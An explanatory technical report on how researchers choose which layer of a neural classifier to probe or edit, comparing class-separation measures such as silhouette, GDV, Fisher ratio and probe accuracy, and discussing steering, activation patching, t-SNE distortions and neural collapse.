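# Choosing which layer of a classifier to read or modify: what class clusters show and where they mislead

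## What does it mean to read or change a layer of a classifier?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which pass a picture through a series of mathematical operations, called layers, and end with one score per category. Training on labelled examples adjusts the numbers inside each layer until the scores match the labels, but nobody specifies what an intermediate layer should compute. To understand or correct a trained network, researchers therefore often work on one layer at a time. Some want to read a property of the input from the layer, such as whether a photograph shows stripes or carries a watermark. Others want to alter what passes through the layer to change the network's output. Both must choose a layer, and a network may have dozens. A common shortcut is to measure how well the categories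 separate into clusters at each layer and choose the layer where they separate best, which is often a deep one.

### Cutting the network in two

Take a classifier that sorts photographs of animals into zebra, horse, tiger, dog and so on. Choose any layer l. The layers up to and including l form a front part, h, and the remaining layers form a back part, g, so that the whole network f is

f(x) = g(h(x)).

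Here x is the photograph and h(x) is its activation at layer l, a vector of numbers. The back part g turns that vector into one score per class (a logit), and the class with the highest score is the prediction. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) calls the two parts the "feature extractor" and the "model head", while *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2021) calls them the "bottom" and the "top". Moving the cut later shifts layers from g to h, so g is almost the entire network when the cut is near the input and may be a single linear map when it is just before the output.

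The vector h(x) can be very large. In a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture, a layer produces a grid of positions with many channels at each. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, flatten this grid into one vector of width × height × channels. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, found that impractical for the first layers of the image classifier Inception v3, where the flattened vector has a few million numbers. For ResNet-50, another network, they pooled each channel over the grid, which reduces a late layer of 7 × 7 × 2,048 values to 2,048. Pooling discards information about where in the picture a pattern occurs. Vision transformers split the image into patches and keep a separate vector, or token, for each patch, plus a global token used for the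 final decision. A researcher who reports a result "at layer 9" of such a model has also chosen which tokens to use.

### Reading a layer

The standard reading instrument is the linear probe, a small classifier that takes h(x) as its input. Alain and Bengio trained one at every layer, using

softmax(W h(x) + b),

where W and b are the probe's own weights and softmax converts scores into probabilities. The network stays frozen while the probe trains, and they compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine. Because fitting such a probe is a convex problem, training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. A low error on images held out from training means that flat boundaries in the layer's space divide the groups well. This is linear separability, and it does not require the groups to form compact clusters.

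Alain and Bengio trained probes to predict the network's own classes, but they pointed out that a probe can use any other set of labels. Kim and colleagues used this idea to find concepts such as "striped" in a network. They collect photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, run both through h, and train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The boundary is a hyperplane, w · h(x) + b = 0, and the vector w perpendicular to it is the concept activation vector (CAV) for "striped" at that layer. For some concepts, 30 photographs were enough. Because any two sets of photographs yield a vector, even two random sets, Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times with new random photographs, and discard a concept if its measured influence on a class does not differ reliably from chance.

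There is a simpler way to get a direction. Average the activations of the striped images, average those of the unstriped images, and subtract:

v = mean of h(x) over striped images − mean of h(x) over unstriped images.

This mean-difference direction and the CAV often differ. Suppose a layer held two numbers per image. Stripes raise the first number by 1 and leave the second alone, while brightness, which varies widely from photo to photo, raises both equally. If the two sets of images are equally bright on average, the mean difference is (1, 0), which is the change stripes make to the activation. The best separating boundary uses the first number minus the second, since the subtraction cancels brightness, so the CAV points along (1, −1). The CAV is therefore better for detecting stripes but worse for adding them to an activation, because it also lowers the second number, which stripes don't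 affect.

Pahde and colleagues found this trade-off in real networks. They used three image datasets where they controlled the concept, for example by adding a timestamp to some skin-lesion photographs, so they could compute the true direction by comparing each image with and without it. Across all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network, the classifier-based vectors separated the two groups better, but the mean-difference vectors were closer to the true direction. So even within a single layer, the vector that separates the groups best may not be the one closest to the true direction.

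### Changing a layer

In an intervention, we replace h(x) with another vector h′ while the network runs, compute g's scores from h′, and compare them with the original scores. Almost all interventions in this literature are variants of three operations.

The simplest is to add a vector:

h′ = h(x) + αv,

where the number α sets the strength. With a fixed v this is steering, a technique now common in language models, where Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, take v to be the mean difference between responses that show a behaviour and responses that do not. Abid and colleagues use addition on image classifiers to explain mistakes. One of their examples is a zebra that the network labels as an African hunting dog. They search for a small weighted combination of concept vectors that, added to the activation, makes g return "zebra", and a large positive weight on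 "stripes" suggests that the stripes in the photo were too faint. They cap each weight so that the edited activation never contains more of a concept than the example images did, since g may respond erratically to vectors unlike anything in its training.

Kim and colleagues calculate how fast the score for class k would rise if a very small multiple of the CAV were added to the activation. This rate is the slope ∇gₖ(h(x)) · v. They measure how much the class "zebra" depends on stripes by the share of zebra photographs with a positive slope. They call the procedure TCAV, for testing with concept activation vectors.

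The second operation removes a direction by projecting it out:

h′ = h(x) − (v · h(x) / ‖v‖²) v.

Afterwards the activation has no component along v at all. Zero may be an unnatural value, however, if ordinary unstriped photographs have an average component of, say, 3. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a version for image classifiers that avoids this by setting the component to the average found in images without the concept. For v of length 1 and an average clean activation z, it reads

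h′ = h(x) + (v · z − v · h(x)) v.

In this form, projection is addition with a strength that depends on the image, and *From Hope to Safety* (2023) uses one such formula both to suppress a concept and to insert one. The usual purpose is to neutralise a spurious cue, a feature that accompanies a class in the training data without being a valid reason for the label, such as a copyright tag on photographs of horses. Delzer and Bender warn that the projection acts on every image, with or without the cue, so it does damage wherever the cue's direction overlaps with valid features the network relies on.

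The third operation, replacement (also known as activation patching), needs no direction. It runs a second image x′ through the network and copies part of h(x′) into h(x). Copying all of it would be pointless, since g would then return exactly f(x′), whatever the layer. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, copy only the positions that a visual cue occupies, taking them from a matched image without the cue:

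h′ = (1 − M) ⊙ h(x) + M ⊙ h(x′),

where M is a mask with ones at the cue's positions and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The inserted values come from a real run of the same network, which makes them more natural than zeros or noise. The price is a matched pair of images, identical except for the cue.

How one judges the outcome matters for all three operations. In an example from *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence in Deep Vision Networks* (2025), a network labelled a photograph "driveway" with 69% confidence. Removing a concept from the activation left the label unchanged, and then adding another concept changed it, in one trial to "runway" with 57% confidence. An edit can shift the scores substantially without changing the top label, so counting changed labels will miss some real effects.

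### Classes and concepts

In the running example, "zebra" is a class because the network was trained to output it. "Striped" is a concept, a property that a researcher has named but that the network wasn't trained to output. Delzer and Bender distinguish the two by giving every image one label for its class and another for whether the concept is present.

Class separation, which has several formulas, measures how compact the zebras, tigers and horses each are at a layer and how far apart the groups are. It doesn't measure whether striped animals are separated from plain ones. A layer could hold zebras in one tight cluster and tigers in another, far away, and score very well whether or not a flat boundary still divided striped animals from plain ones. Another layer could mix zebras with tigers but keep both cleanly apart from horses, which is all that a probe for stripes requires. A researcher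 who wants to remove stripes, or a watermark, and chooses the layer by class separation is therefore measuring something other than what they want to change.

The confusion can also come from the examples. If most of the striped photographs show zebras and most of the unstriped ones show dogs, a probe for "striped" will largely separate zebras from dogs, and editing along its direction will shift the class as well. Delzer and Bender's remedy is to train the CAV within a single class, which here might mean comparing dogs in striped jumpers with dogs in plain ones.

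Some probed properties are coarser groupings of the classes. In *Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior*, Tucker, Kuhl and colleagues (2022) probed the third layer of a ten-class image classifier for whether the picture showed an animal or a vehicle. They then adjusted each activation until the probe's output was correct. Accuracy on the original ten classes rose from about 51% to 53% without retraining the classifier.

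The terms are even less clear in work on language models, which predict text and have no list of animal classes. When papers on steering these models report how well "classes" separate, the classes are usually two contrasted sets of inputs, such as flattering and candid answers. This report calls that concept separation. Evidence from language models applies to image classifiers only by analogy.

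### Why the choice of layer matters

A concept may be readable at every layer but appear to matter at only some of them. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) looked for "striped" in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their linear classifiers detected stripes with more than 96% accuracy at every layer they tested. At the second-to-last layer tested, moving along the striped direction raised the scores for tiger and leopard, but at earlier layers the same test indicated that these classes did not respond to stripes. On a synthetic dataset of coloured shapes, the measured influence for "cross" was positive at one layer and negative at the next. In the ImageNet network, layers disagreed completely on about 2% of the concept and class pairs they examined and substantially on 14%, which testing a single layer would not have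 revealed.

The direct remedy is a layer sweep, which tries the same probe or intervention at every candidate layer. For probes this takes fairly little compute, since one pass through the network yields the activations of every layer. Interventions take more, because g must run again for each edit. Hundia and colleagues considered 22 layers of each language model and five strengths at each layer, which makes 110 evaluations for one behaviour in one model, or 1,650 for the five behaviours and three models in their study. Replacement multiplies the count by the number of positions, as *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) points out for models that control robots. With 12 layers and 50 tokens, a full map for one pair of images takes 600 passes.

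Comparing edits across layers requires suitable test images as well as computing time. To judge whether an edit has removed a classifier's reliance on copyright tags, one needs images of horses without tags and of other animals with them, which a biased dataset lacks. Delzer and Bender found that tuning on such images becomes unreliable when they are scarce, so a sweep across layers may then pick the best-scoring layer by luck.

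It is therefore appealing to choose a layer using only stored activations, without any edited runs. *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (2026) fits a probe at each layer of a language model and intervenes where the probe most reliably ranks positive examples above negative ones. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) steers a language model at every layer where the steering vector, used as a classifier, has an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) above 0.7. *TopoSteer* (2026) also ranks a language model's layers from stored activations, using its own geometric score. Researchers working on image classifiers more often apply the same idea by habit. Delzer and Bender describe a late layer, such as the second to last, as the usual place to compute a CAV because deep layers disentangle high-level concepts, but they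 note that some concepts are better represented earlier.

The shortcut merges the question of where information can be read with the question of where a change takes effect. The first depends only on h, because training a probe uses only that layer's activations and the labels. The second also depends on g, the back part of the network, because the slope ∇gₖ(h(x)) · v is computed from it. Two networks with the same h and different g would give identical probe results at that layer but could respond quite differently to the same edit. Tucker and colleagues describe how probe results and the effects of edits can also differ within one network. If two neurons carry the same information and g uses only the first, a probe may rely on the second, and an edit along the probe's direction then does nothing. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and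 colleagues (2026) accordingly treat a successful probe as evidence that information is present, but only as a hypothesis about whether the network uses it.

The best layer to read and the best layer to change are sometimes different. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) studies a vision transformer that counts objects. The count could be read most accurately from the objects' tokens in the final layers, where replacing those tokens no longer changed the prediction. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) reports a smaller gap in one language model, where probes peaked at layer 8 and steering was strongest at layers 5 to 7, but no such gap in a second model of the same architecture. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a detection score to select one layer for detection, and the measured effect on the output to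 select a block of five neighbouring layers for steering. Selecting the steering layers this way requires the sweep over layers that the shortcut is meant to avoid.

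## How is the separation of classes at a layer measured?

Choosing a layer by class separation requires one number per layer. Every measure uses labelled images, preferably ones the network did not train on, and their activations h(x) at each candidate layer. Some measures compare distances within classes to distances between classes. Others fit a flat boundary between classes, or cluster the activations without the labels and check whether the clusters match the classes. The measures can give conflicting results for the same layer, and rescaling one coordinate can be enough to cause this.

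### Measures based on distance

The silhouette score compares each image's distance to its own class with its distance to the nearest other class. For image i, let a(i) be the mean distance from its activation to those of the other images in its class, and b(i) the mean distance to the images of whichever other class is closest on average. Then

s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max(a(i), b(i)).

If a zebra image's activations lie on average 2 units from those of other zebras and 8 units from those of horses, the nearest other class, the image's silhouette score is (8 − 2)/8 = 0.75. The layer's score is the mean over all images and lies between −1 and 1. Values near 0 mean that the classes barely separate, and a negative value means that images tend to lie closer to another class than to their own. Shifting or rotating the activations, or multiplying them all by the same number, leaves the score unchanged,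 but stretching a single coordinate can change it. Distances tend to become more similar in spaces with many dimensions, which pulls silhouette scores towards 0, so a very wide layer may score lower than a narrow one for that reason alone.

The formula measures how distinct any set of groups is, whether or not the groups are classes. In *Latent Cluster Analysis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Wulff, Lanza and colleagues (2026) scored groups that a clustering algorithm had found in the layers of a robot-control model. The score also depends on preprocessing. When Wulff and colleagues first compressed the activations to 100 dimensions, the mean silhouette rose from 0.084 to 0.132, while the average number of groups fell from about 15,700 to 26.

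Schilling, Metzner and colleagues (2019), in *How deep is deep enough?*, designed the Generalized Discrimination Value (GDV) to compare layers of different widths. They standardise each coordinate by subtracting its mean over all images, dividing by its standard deviation and halving the result. Then they compute

GDV = (1/√D) × (mean distance within classes − mean distance between classes),

where D is the number of coordinates. The first mean gives every class equal weight and the second gives every pair of classes equal weight. More negative values indicate better separation, and randomly shuffled labels give a value around 0. Schilling and colleagues describe −1 as perfect separation and the measure as independent of the number of classes. For two equally large classes, −1 is indeed the lowest possible value, which they reach when each class collapses to a single point. Ten equally large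 classes, however, cannot score below about −0.75 by the same formula. A GDV is therefore safer for comparing layers on one dataset than for comparing datasets with different numbers of classes.

Schilling and colleagues tested the measure on two Gaussian clusters in a plane, centred at (0, 0) and (1, 1). With a variance of 0.04 along each axis, the clusters hardly overlapped and the GDV was −0.72. With a variance of 1, they overlapped heavily and the GDV was −0.14.

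Because of the standardisation, the GDV is unaffected by stretching one coordinate but changes when coordinates are mixed, as they are in most layers of a network. Schilling and colleagues generated 10,000 artificial datasets with an average GDV of −0.115 and multiplied each by a random square matrix, which changed the GDV by between about −0.1 and +0.1. A random square matrix is almost always invertible, so the multiplication preserved all the information and the linear separability, yet it could shift the GDV by nearly as much as its average size.

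Fisher-type ratios divide the scatter between classes by the scatter within them. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026), a study of models that make predictions from tables, uses this version at each layer:

Fisher ratio = Σ n_c ‖μ_c − μ‖² / Σ ‖h(x_i) − μ_c‖².

The sum in the numerator runs over the classes, where class c has n_c examples and mean activation μ_c, and μ is the mean of all the activations. The sum in the denominator runs over all examples, each compared with the mean of its own class. The ratio is at least 0 and has no upper limit. Like the silhouette, it stays the same when the activations are shifted, rotated or uniformly scaled, but it can change when one coordinate is stretched. The Calinski–Harabasz index, common in cluster analysis software, multiplies this ratio by a factor that depends only on the numbers of examples and classes, so it ranks the layers of a network in the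 same order.

*The Concept Allocation Zone* (Henry, 2026) uses a similar measure for the separation of concepts in language models, where the two groups are contrasted texts. It divides the distance between the group means by the square root of the groups' average total variance. For groups of equal size, the Fisher ratio is a quarter of the square of this number, so the two measures again rank layers identically. Henry notes that his measure differs from Fisher's original criterion, which considers only the spread along the direction that separates the groups. His denominator adds up the variance of every coordinate, including those unrelated to the concept, and in language models a few coordinates often account for most of the total. Two layers with the same score can therefore differ in how accurately the best possible classifier would divide the groups. The Mahalanobis distance corrects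 for this by using the inverse of the full covariance matrix, but computing that inverse is numerically unstable when there are many coordinates.

### Separation along one direction

The index d′ (read "d-prime") considers only how the activations spread along one line. Hundia and colleagues, who take it from earlier work by Braun, apply it to the mean-difference direction v in language models. If μ is the midpoint between the two group means, each activation a gets the coordinate

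κ = 2 (a − μ) · v / ‖v‖²,

which places the group means at −1 and +1. Then

d′ = |mean of κ₊ − mean of κ₋| / √(½ (var κ₊ + var κ₋)),

where κ₊ and κ₋ are the coordinates of the two groups. The numerator is always 2, so d′ depends entirely on how widely each group spreads around its mean along this line. In an example that Hundia and colleagues draw, the denominator is 0.65 and d′ is about 3.1. The index has no upper limit and handles only two groups, so a ten-class network requires a separate value for each pair of classes or for each class against the rest.

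Two classes can have a low d′ and still be perfectly separable by a linear boundary. In the earlier example of stripes and brightness, stripes raise the first number by 1, but brightness affects it too. If brightness has a standard deviation of 5, d′ along the mean difference is only 1/5 = 0.2, yet the CAV's direction separates the two groups perfectly.

A high d′ can also be misleading, because the same activations are used to determine the direction v and to compute the scores. Suppose a layer has 4,096 independent coordinates with equal spread, and inputs are randomly assigned to two groups of 300. The group means still differ by chance, and d′ along the line between them is about 5. The inflation is usually smaller for real activations, which vary in fewer independent directions. Computing d′ on inputs not used to determine v avoids this inflation.

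### Measures based on boundaries and groups

Probe accuracy is the share of images that a linear probe assigns to the right class. With two groups, researchers also report the AUC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Any invertible linear transformation of a layer preserves linear separability, since the probe can undo it with different weights. A trained probe's accuracy may still change slightly, because training usually penalises large weights and may stop early.

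A probe's accuracy depends heavily on which examples it is scored on. When a layer has more coordinates than there are training examples, a flat boundary can almost always divide those examples perfectly, whatever their labels. *RAPTOR* (2026) tested 28 layers on each of six text datasets and found that a linear classifier could reach zero training error in 152 of the 168 cases. Training accuracy is then of little use for ranking layers. Accuracy on held-out examples can rank them, but only until it levels off. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, a 2025 study of image classifiers, notes that all layers after that point look identical by this measure. *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the GDV alongside accuracy because accuracy does not measure how far apart two clusters are.

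Schilling and colleagues also object that probe accuracy depends on the added classifier as well as the layer. They are right about the score, although a probe on a frozen network does not change the activations. The added classifier can also introduce noise. In *DIRECTPROBE*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) found that accuracy varied by up to about 8% between training runs of the same classifier on one language task.

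Zhou and Srikumar's DirectProbe measures separation without a trained probe. It starts with every example as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters that share a label. It rejects a merger if the convex hull of the new cluster, the smallest convex region containing its points, would overlap a cluster with a different label. If the procedure ends with one cluster per label, flat boundaries can separate the labels. For a task with 17 parts of speech, Zhou and Srikumar obtained 17 clusters from each of four language models and 1,487 from a fifth, RoBERTa-large. A linear classifier on RoBERTa-large still fitted 99.97% of the training examples, so a high cluster count may come from a few points that are hard to separate.

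In a different approach, a clustering algorithm groups the activations without the labels, and the researcher then measures how well the groups match the classes. The Rand index is the share of image pairs on which the two groupings agree, either by putting both images together or by keeping them apart. As *Adjusted Concordance Index* (2015) explains, this share tends towards its maximum as the number of clusters grows, even if the match is poor. The adjusted Rand index therefore subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

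ARI = (index − expected index) / (maximum index − expected index).

The adjusted Rand index is 1 for identical groupings, 0 for chance agreement and negative for agreement below chance. *Minimum adjusted Rand index for two clusterings of a given size* (2020) derives a bound on the lowest possible value, which depends on the cluster sizes. Anything the clustering algorithm is sensitive to also affects the index. The index is high only if the classes are the most prominent grouping in the layer, which is a much stronger condition than a linear probe requires.

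### Six points on which the measures disagree

Suppose a layer has two coordinates and we record three images from each of two classes:

- Class A: (−10, 1), (0, 1), (10, 1)
- Class B: (−10, −1), (0, −1), (10, −1)

The horizontal line through zero separates the classes, so a linear probe classifies every point correctly. The silhouette is negative, however. The point (−10, 1) lies 10 and 20 units from the other two points of class A, so its mean distance to them is a = 15. Its distances to the points of class B are 2, √104 ≈ 10.20 and √404 ≈ 20.10, with mean b ≈ 10.77. Its silhouette is therefore (10.77 − 15)/15 ≈ −0.28, and by symmetry the other three end points have the same value. For the middle point (0, 1), a = 10 and b = (2 + 10.20 + 10.20)/3 ≈ 7.47, which gives −0.25. The mean over all six points is about −0.27, so these perfectly separable classes score below 0, the value for barely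 separated classes.

If we now divide the first coordinate by 10, the end point becomes (−1, 1), with a = 1.5 and b = (2 + 2.24 + 2.83)/3 ≈ 2.35, so its silhouette is (2.35 − 1.5)/2.35 ≈ 0.36. The middle point has a = 1 and b ≈ 2.16, so its silhouette is about 0.54. The mean is now about +0.42, although the same horizontal line still separates the classes.

| Measure | Original points | First coordinate divided by 10 |
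|---|---|---|
| Mean silhouette | −0.27 | +0.42 |
| Fisher ratio | 0.015 | 1.5 |
| Adjusted Rand index, two k-means clusters | −0.22 | 1 |
| GDV | −0.28 | −0.28 |
| d′ | infinite | infinite |
| Linear probe accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| DirectProbe clusters | 2 | 2 |

The adjusted Rand index changes the most. K-means searches for the grouping with the smallest total squared distance from each point to the mean of its group. On the original points, the best two groups split left from right regardless of class, but after the rescaling they match the classes. d′ is infinite because neither class has any spread along the mean-difference direction.

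If the original points came from layer 5 and the rescaled ones from layer 6, the silhouette, the Fisher ratio and the adjusted Rand index would all be higher for layer 6, while a probe would score the same on both layers. Such a change is realistic because batch normalisation, which is standard in image classifiers, rescales each channel separately.

This test leaves the GDV unchanged, but rotating the original points by 45 degrees moves it from −0.28 to +0.22. The rotation changes no distance between the points and leaves the silhouette at −0.27. The GDV changes because each new coordinate mixes the two old ones, so standardising the new coordinates no longer shrinks the long horizontal spread. Listing the second coordinate twice, which adds no information, also moves the GDV, from −0.28 to −0.44.

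Conversely, a high mean silhouette doesn't guarantee that a concept shared by several classes is linearly separable. If tigers, horses and zebras form three tight clusters along a straight line, with horses in the middle, the mean silhouette is close to 1, but no flat boundary can separate the striped animals from the horses.

The GDV measures clustering, not linear separability, but published work sometimes treats the two as the same property. *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026) computed the GDV of four sentence patterns at each layer of the language model BERT. It interprets the minimum, about −0.072 at layer 4, as the point of optimal linear separability, but that value indicates only weak clustering.

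### How whitening can change the result

The effect of scale is large in real networks too. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) compares reading with steering for five emotions in language models that also accept sound and images. One test assigned each activation to the emotion with the nearest mean. This was correct for 24% to 40% of raw activations, where guessing would give 20%, and for more than 90% after whitening. Whitening standardises every coordinate and removes the correlations between them, so that the activations spread equally in all directions.

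Wang and colleagues attribute the poor raw result to one or two directions of very large variance that dominate the means of all five emotions. The six points show how this can happen. In their original positions, the nearest-mean rule classifies all six correctly because the two class means have the same first coordinate. If class A moves 1 unit to the right, a tenth of the spacing between its points, the rule misclassifies (−9, 1) and (10, −1), although the horizontal boundary still separates the classes. Small differences between means in a high-variance direction can outweigh consistent differences in other directions.

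The jump from below 40% to above 90% therefore reflects the scale of the activations more than missing information. A researcher who relied on raw distances would have concluded that the models barely distinguish the emotions. But whitening also requires choices. The study's main model has 3,584 numbers per activation and the dataset contains only 375 inputs, so most directions show no variation in the sample. The result may depend on how whitening handles those directions.

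### What two-dimensional plots preserve and distort

Researchers often judge class separation by eye, from a plot with one coloured dot per image. The most popular method, t-SNE, first converts distances between activations into neighbour probabilities. For an activation xᵢ, the probability of choosing xⱼ as its neighbour is proportional to exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²). t-SNE adjusts σᵢ so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours, which the user sets with the perplexity parameter. It then arranges the dots in the plane so that neighbour probabilities computed from the distances between them match the originals as closely as possible.

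t-SNE largely preserves which points are near each other. Earlier proofs show that sufficiently well-separated, roughly round clusters will appear as clusters in the plot. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that clusters in the plot need not be well separated in the data. Adding a constant C to every squared distance multiplies all the terms for xᵢ by the same factor, exp(−C / 2σᵢ²), which cancels when t-SNE converts them into probabilities. The plot therefore stays the same, even though the clusters in the data may have almost vanished.

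If images of the same class lie 1 unit apart and images of different classes lie 3 units apart, the silhouette is 1 − 1/3 ≈ 0.67. Adding 1,000 to every squared distance changes the squared distances from 1 and 9 to 1,001 and 1,009. The silhouette falls to about 0.004, but t-SNE has the same set of possible plots for both datasets. Bergam and colleagues proved that a t-SNE plot with perfect clusters can come from data with any silhouette strictly between 0 and 1. Two layers could therefore produce identical t-SNE plots even if one separates the classes well and the other hardly separates them at all.

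Plots can also hide structure. Bergam and colleagues made the two visible clusters of one dataset disappear from its plot by adding a single point at the dataset's centre. They also proved that t-SNE cannot show an extreme outlier as far from everything else, and in their experiments it often placed distant points inside ordinary clusters. Switching to another method does not solve the underlying problem, because theoretical work they cite shows that any plot with a fixed, small number of dimensions misrepresents the neighbourhoods of almost all datasets.

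Comparing layers with t-SNE is also difficult because the position of a well-separated cluster can depend heavily on the random seed, and adding new images changes the whole map. Hoyt and Owen (2021), in *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour*, plotted successive layers of two image classifiers. They used the same seed throughout and first reduced nearly every layer to 50 dimensions, which made the plots easier to compare but did not give them a common scale of separation. The plots were still useful for deciding what to look at. In some layers of a clothing classifier, the class "bag" formed two distant groups, and the photographs showed that one had handles well clear of the body and the other did not.

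Principal component analysis (PCA) gives a more reproducible plot by projecting the activations onto the two directions with the greatest variance. Hoyt and Owen note that new images can also be added without moving the old ones. But the directions of greatest variance do not always separate the classes. In the six-point example, the first principal component is the horizontal coordinate, along which the classes coincide completely. If the layer had one more coordinate with a large spread unrelated to class, a two-dimensional PCA plot would show the classes fully mixed, even though a linear probe could separate them perfectly.

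## Do classes become more separated in deeper layers?

In most trained image classifiers, classes become more separated in deeper layers, and the layers near the output usually separate the training classes best. Depending on the network, the dataset and the measure, separation may increase steadily with depth or only in the last few layers. Some early layers slightly reduce it.

### The argument from the last layer

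The final step of a classifier is usually a linear map from the last hidden layer to the class scores. The boundaries this map produces between classes are flat, so the network classifies well only if the earlier layers have made the classes linearly separable. Training adjusts all layers to reduce the same final error, and one layer can reshape the activations only so much, so each layer plausibly does some of the separating. Alain and Bengio argued in 2016 that training directly pushes the last layer towards linear separability, and that any linear separability in earlier layers is a by-product.

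A layer can make information about the image easier for a linear classifier to use, but it cannot add any, because its only input is the output of the layer before it. Suppose the points of class A fill a disc and the points of class B form a ring around it, so that no straight line separates them. If the next layer computes each point's distance from the centre, a single threshold on that distance separates the classes, even though the layer has discarded the angle.

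Alain and Bengio tested the idea with probes on a ResNet-50 trained to recognise the 1,000 ImageNet classes. On held-out images, the probe error was 99% at the input, 94% after the first block of layers, 76% after the seventh, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the sixteenth and last. The error rose only once between blocks, by one percentage point. Later blocks also have more channels, which gives the probes more numbers to work with, but this cannot fully explain the drop. The number of channels stayed at 1,024 from the eighth block to the thirteenth, and the error still fell from 77% to 51%.

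They called the trend "purely an indirect consequence" of the constraint on the last layer. That was an interpretation, and they recommended further study of why the trend is so regular. One of their experiments shows that the trend is not automatic. They built a 128-layer network for handwritten digits, with a connection that let the signal bypass the first half. The network learned the task, but the probes found no useful signal in the bypassed half.

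Some linear separability also arises without training. In a small digit classifier with random weights, Alain and Bengio found that probe error fell from 8% at the input to 2% in later layers, with the largest gain at the first ReLU, the operation that sets negative values to zero. A lemma in *The Separation Capacity of Random Neural Networks* (2021) helps explain this. Suppose that for every image of class A, a ReLU layer has at least one neuron that is positive for that image and zero for all images of class B. Then the sum of these neurons' outputs is positive for class A and zero for class B, so a flat boundary separates the two. A wide layer may contain such neurons by chance. *Two-Layer Random ReLU Networks Can Separate Disjoint Classes* (2026) continues this theory. *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* reports that training increased the separability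 of object classes across the layers of two image classifiers, AlexNet and VGG-16.

### Clusters can form late

Classes may become easier to separate linearly while still overlapping as clusters. Schilling and colleagues therefore tracked the GDV, which is lower when clusters are tighter and farther apart, across the layers of fully connected 15-layer networks. They used test images from MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of animals and vehicles).

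| Dataset | Layers before rapid improvement | GDV at the end of rapid improvement |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | about −0.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2 | about −0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | about −0.1 |

In the initial layers on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the GDV stayed flat or rose, and a rise means worse separation. On all three datasets, it then fell rapidly for about five layers before levelling off or falling more slowly. On CIFAR-10, the GDV was about −0.03 for the raw pixels and still only about −0.1 at layer 15.

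Schilling and colleagues also trained networks with 3, 7, 11 and 15 layers on CIFAR-10, and class separation followed the same curve from layer to layer in all of them. Layer 3 separated the classes about equally well whether it was the last of 3 layers or had 12 more after it. This is some evidence against the argument from the last layer, which implies that a layer close to the output should separate the classes better.

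Their results for a ResNet50 are harder to interpret because the network had learned the ImageNet classes, but they measured its GDV on classes from another collection, Caltech-101. Separation did not improve rapidly in any of the 175 layers, except in the fully connected layer just before the output, where the GDV dropped sharply. They attribute this to the difficulty of the images and the mismatch between the two sets of classes. The test therefore provides little evidence about how the network separates its own classes, but it suggests that other categories may be hard to read from it.

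Later measurements support late clustering. In *Hidden Classification Layers*, Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete (2023) computed the GDV for three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The GDV fell slightly or fluctuated in the early layers and dropped sharply only in the last ones. They then attached a linear classifier to each hidden layer and added its errors to the training objective, so that training directly pushed every layer to separate the classes. The GDV improved in almost all cases, and the test accuracy of a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 rose from 86.3% to 89.0%. Ordinary training evidently leaves classes less separated in many hidden layers than they could be.

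Classes can also separate in a network trained without labels. Schilling and colleagues trained a deep belief network, which learns to model its inputs, on MNIST. The digit classes separated further for about 30 layers, then slowly began to merge again.

### Neural collapse at the last layer

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, examined what happens when training continues after a network already classifies practically all its training images correctly. They call this period the terminal phase. In the last hidden layer, the activations of the training images approached a very regular arrangement, which they named neural collapse. It has four properties:

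- NC1: The activations of each class shrink towards their class mean, so the within-class covariance Σ_W approaches zero.
- NC2: The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and equally far apart in angle. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two approaches −1/(C − 1).
- NC3: The final layer's weights align with the class means. If W is the weight matrix and the columns of M are the centred class means, then Wᵀ/‖W‖ − M/‖M‖ approaches zero.
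- NC4: The network's prediction becomes the class whose mean is nearest to the activation.

With three classes, the means form an equilateral triangle and are 120 degrees apart as seen from the centre. With ten classes, the angle between any two means is about 96 degrees.

NC3 matters for interventions. The score for class k is wₖ · h(x) + bₖ, so the direction that raises the zebra score fastest relative to the horse score is the zebra weight vector minus the horse weight vector. Under full collapse, this direction is parallel to the one from the horse mean to the zebra mean, so the mean difference is also the most effective direction at that layer for turning a horse prediction into a zebra prediction. The four properties give no similar guarantee for stripes or a watermark, and NC1 implies that differences within a class shrink.

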